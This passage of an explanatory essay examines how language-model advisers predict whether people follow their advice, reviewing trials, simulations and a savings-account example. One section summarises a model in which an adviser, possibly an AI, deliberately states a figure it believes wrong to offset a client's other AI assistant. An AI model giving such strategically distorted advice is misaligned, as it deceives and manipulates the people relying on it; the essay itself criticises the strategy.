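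This second participant suggested assuming that the forecast is correct for every action the person considers. People already do something similar when they deliberate, imagining several actions even if the way they reason allows only one. A sceptic objected that either the oracle could be wrong or the choice was an illusion. The participant replied by imagining an oracle that announces the world will follow the laws of physics. Someone considering an action that physics will prevent them from taking still assumes that those laws hold in the world they imagine.

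The comparison works best for forecasts whose truth doesn't depend on the choice. Suppose the oracle tells a player in Newcomb's problem "you will win exactly $1,000". That can't be true if the player takes one box, which yields a million dollars or nothing. If the player assumes that the forecast is correct for every action, they can't consistently imagine taking one box. Otherwise, taking one box would make an oracle that never errs wrong.

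Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* examines choices by people who already know what their choice will lead to. Gallow argues that this knowledge creates no new problem for the causal theory, though many philosophers have thought it does. In Gallow's view, the difficulties are either old ones in a new form or problems for theories of what it means to suppose that something had happened differently.

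The oracle could help the traveller by stating what its forecast covers. If it says "You will die in either city", he has no reason to travel, but if it says "You will go to Aleppo and die there", Damascus may still be safe. He can't tell which it means from its perfect record, because each forecast was tested only against the action that somebody took.

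## What language models assume about the people they advise

A language model's expectations about its users come from the text it learned from and from later training. Nobody writes down a response policy for a chatbot, as the engineers who designed newer collision warnings did when they chose a probability that the pilot would start to obey in any given second. Researchers can test a model's expectations by asking it what people will do and comparing its answer with what people did. They can also measure how people respond to a chatbot's advice.

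### How often people act on a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, chose health, careers or relationships, and most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies and also received some advice. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

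| Participants | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All who discussed a personal problem | 75.6% |
| Chatbot had their personal details | 77.7% |
| Chatbot did not have them | 73.6% |
| Control group (hobbies) | 59.5% |
| Conversations about health | 73.0% |
| Conversations about relationships | 70.5% |
| Conversations about careers | 64.8% |

The last three figures come from a separate analysis, in which software sorted the conversations by topic, so they don't average to the overall rate. Only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant.

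The researchers rated each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and found no clear link between this rating and whether people followed it. People were most likely to act on advice about moderately serious problems, but 62 per cent of those with the most serious problems also said they had followed it.

These rates overstate adherence, because they include people who would have done the same thing without the advice. If half of all participants would have done so anyway, a rate of 75.6 per cent implies an adherence level of about 0.51. If 30 per cent would have, the level is about 0.65. The control group can't be used to estimate this share, because its members received different advice. The rates also rely on self-reports, which can understate lapses. Airline pilots, for example, reported far fewer lapses than radar recorded.

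People seem to judge the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted a chatbot's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications.

The trial found no lasting benefit from personal advice compared with talking about hobbies. Participants who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are both more likely to act and more likely to feel better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long experiment, found marginally worse emotional health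 among people who discussed emotional issues with an AI than among people who discussed politics.

Luettgau and colleagues tested one conversation with one model, now old, and a filter removed potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Their results still suggest that an adviser could correctly predict whether people will follow its advice but be wrong about how much following it will help them.

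### Simulated savers who always comply

Research on financial advice has mostly had to leave out the user's response. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's lives from age 22. For each year of a simulated life, their program took a request written by someone in similar circumstances, updated its figures, sent it to GPT-5.2 and carried out the recommendations.

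The simulation applies the full-compliance assumption every year for a lifetime. Nearly all simulated people over 30 built up substantial savings, and more than 99 per cent invested in shares. Many retired with over $1 million, according to Stanford GSB, whereas about 40 per cent of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 in savings.

The contrast measures how far the advice differs from people's habits, not how much a chatbot would increase their wealth. Choukhmane and colleagues study only the advice, and say that its effect on households also depends on how strongly people respond to it. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that very little is known about whether people act on the advice.

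Following the advice perfectly would not always be best for the user either. The simulated people cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings. A real person who ignored that part of the advice might do better.

### What a model chooses and what it expects people to choose

Many studies of rationality in language models ask a model to make a choice itself. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. Most of the models outperformed the people and came close to the best possible strategy. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models choose more rationally when they reason before answering.

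These results don't show what a model expects of its users. A model might predict mistakes that it wouldn't make itself, as a strong chess player can with a beginner. Models also don't always choose rationally. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt encouraged them to think of the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical necessity. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

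Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested language models' predictions directly, using records of people's choices in 9,831 problems that each offered two gambles. In this test, a rational player picks the gamble with the higher expected value. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so a rational player would choose it over a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

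The researchers asked models what a person would choose and measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with the expected-value rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with what people chose. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

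Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions matched the rule much less well (0.28), but they also matched people less well (0.48). Reasoning made the predictions more accurate but also too rational. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 only on abstract gambles, so the error may differ in size for current models and everyday decisions.

Models and people also made the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They saw which bundle of sweets someone had picked and judged how much that person liked one of the sweets. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to interpret others' choices as rational. A user may therefore find a chatbot's account of human behaviour convincing even though it overstates how rationally people act, because the user tends to make the same assumption.

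### Newer tests of prediction

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant affects its predictions of people. They compared "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, with "aligned" versions of the same models, which developers trained further to give answers people approve of. The test covered 10,050 decisions people made while bargaining, negotiating, buying from a seller who might be lying, or playing other games over several rounds.

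The base model predicted people better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers suggest that aligned models predict the behaviour people endorse, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. The aligned models did better on single-round games and on the first round of longer games, before the players had any history together. They also did better on choices between lotteries, which resemble the gambles Liu and colleagues used. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings, because a model can predict better than its base version and still expect people to be more rational than they are. Shapira and colleagues also read the probabilities directly from the models, without letting them reason first.

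Someone who consults a chatbot for months is in some ways like a player in a long game. One bad tip may lead them to ignore the next good one. If the results for games also apply to advice, assistants may predict this reaction poorly.

Researchers also use models to stand in for human participants. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran 11 models, none of them a dedicated reasoning model, through nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. In tasks with a single decision maker, the models came closer to the optimal decision on average than people did. However, the prompts told the models to maximise profit, so the experiments measured how models act in a participant's role, not how they would predict people to act.

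One exception to the average was a task in which participants forecast demand. The researchers measured how far participants adjusted each forecast after an error, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

| | Stable market | Unstable market |
|---|---|---|
| Best adjustment | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 adjusted less than people in both markets. As a result, it was closer than people to the best adjustment in the stable market but much further from it in the unstable one.

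The models often reproduced the direction of an effect found in people, such as ordering too little of a high-profit product. But their answers had the wrong spread and missed much of the variation between people. Training on human data doesn't necessarily solve such problems. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur models, which are fine-tuned on records of human behaviour. These models performed close to chance and did not follow the strategy people used.

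### A savings plan that needs every deposit

If a language model assumes that a user is more rational than she is, both its forecast and its recommendation can be wrong. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two savings accounts to open. The first pays $120 in interest after a year if she makes a deposit every month, but only $10 if she misses one. The second pays about $80 even if she misses a deposit or two.

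A chatbot that expects her to do whatever serves her goals recommends the first account and forecasts $120. In fact, she makes each deposit with probability 0.95. The chance that she makes all twelve is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so she can expect

0.54 × $120 + 0.46 × $10 ≈ $69.

The second account would have been better. The first is better only if she makes each deposit with a probability above about 0.963, so a small overestimate of her reliability can change the recommendation.

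The chatbot also misses the best plan, which is to open the first account and set up an automatic transfer. If the transfer raises the chance of each deposit to 0.99, she can expect about $107. A saver who never forgets gains nothing from an automatic transfer, so a chatbot that assumes she never forgets has no reason to suggest it.

The mistake can continue after she misses a deposit. She may only have forgotten, but if the chatbot interprets this as a rational choice, it may infer that she prefers spending to saving and recommend a smaller monthly amount.

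A chatbot that correctly predicts how savers behave on average can still give poor advice if it misjudges how much they differ. Suppose half of all savers never miss a deposit and the other half make each one with probability 0.9. The average is still 0.95, but the first account now pays about $120 to the reliable savers and $41 to the others, or just over $80 on average. If the chatbot knows nothing about a saver, the two accounts look equally good for her. If it asks how often she missed payments last year, it can recommend the first account to reliable savers and the second to the others, and the average across both groups would rise to about $100.

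Chatbots may also make plans harder to complete by adding steps. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research in which both people and chatbots were far more likely to suggest doing more than to suggest cutting back. An adviser that assumes its user will complete every task has little reason to keep the list short.

### When the client also asks another AI

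A client who has also asked someone else may follow an adviser's advice only partly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an adviser whose client might also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the assistant will recommend, perhaps by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

The client averages their own first estimate with whatever advice they receive, giving more weight to sources they trust more. Let the client's own estimate be μ, with a weight of 1, and let the adviser's weight be w. The adviser wants the client's final estimate to be r, and the assistant will say s. The adviser's best recommendation is then

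r + (r − μ)/w + Δ(r − s).

The second term corrects for the client's own error, and the third shifts the advice in the opposite direction from the assistant's error. The strength of that shift, Δ, is zero if the client never consults the assistant and rises with the probability that they will.

Suppose a client wants to know how much to keep for emergencies. The adviser thinks $10,000 is right and the client guesses the same, but the assistant will say $16,000. The client weighs every source equally and has a 50% chance of consulting the assistant.

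| What the adviser says | Client's estimate without the assistant | Client's estimate with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| $8,150 | $9,080 | $11,380 |
| $4,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |

The model recommends saying $8,150, which reduces the average squared error by about 31 per cent. But clients who don't consult the assistant end up with too little, whereas honest advice would have given them the right figure. If the adviser were certain that the client would consult the assistant, it would say $4,000, a figure it believes is far too low, and the client would settle on $10,000.

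The shift is largest when the client's trust in the assistant is intermediate. The adviser has little reason to offset an assistant with little influence, and it can't offset one that the client trusts almost completely. The remaining error occurs because the adviser doesn't know whether the client will consult the assistant, so it disappears when the client always or never does. The adviser could remove much of this error by asking the client whether they will.

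The formula works only if the client treats the adviser's number as a sincere estimate. A client who discovers that "$4,000" was meant to cancel out another source may stop trusting the adviser. The paper also allows the target r to be an institution's own objective instead of the truth, so a bank that wants clients to hold more cash could use the same formula.

The problem gets worse if the assistant uses the formula too. Suppose the client always hears both sources and the assistant's target is a final estimate of $16,000. Once the adviser says $4,000, the assistant's best response is $34,000, and the adviser's best response to that is minus $14,000. Both keep changing their figures indefinitely because the client's one estimate cannot equal both targets.

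The paper's 69-person forecasting experiment used a simpler adjustment without telling participants. The average final error was 24.9 with the adjustment and 30.3 without it, but this benefit could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from a 15.4-point improvement to a 4.5-point worsening.

The experiment also suggests that people vary too much in how often they consult the personal AI for a single probability to describe them well. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see its recommendation. They succeeded about half the time with four-character codes and a quarter of the time with ten-character ones. But 20 of the 69 never succeeded in these rounds, while three succeeded every time. An adviser that shifted its advice to suit the average participant would mislead the 20 who received no other advice.

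An honest adviser can instead say "$10,000", mention that the client's assistant will probably say $16,000, and explain why it thinks that figure is too high. The paper does not model a client who hears the reasons, so it gives no estimate of how well this would work. But the advice would be true whether or not the client consulted the assistant, and the client could check the argument.

### What researchers want assistants to do

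Liu and colleagues propose that developers train one model to match how people expect others to behave and another to match how people actually behave. An adviser needs the second kind to predict whether a saver will make all twelve deposits. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could use a base model for such predictions and an aligned model to write the advice, though base models' advantage at predicting behavior in bargaining games may not extend to savings.

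Other recommendations are about telling users what the AI assumes. In the savings study, GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares when a request included "I am a woman" than when the same request included "I am a man". MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) says this could reflect a bias learned from training data or a reasonable guess about users' preferences or circumstances, which the AI would ideally make explicit. An assistant could likewise disclose its guess about whether the user will follow through, for example by explaining that "You could retire with $1 million" assumes forty years without a lapse.

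Neither proposal specifies which response a forecast should assume. Asking users about their past behaviour would help an assistant predict what they will do, but may also change what they do. In the UK trial, giving the chatbot users' personal details raised the share of people who said they followed its advice by about four percentage points. An assistant that learns about its users to predict whether they will follow its advice therefore has to account for the effect of that knowledge.
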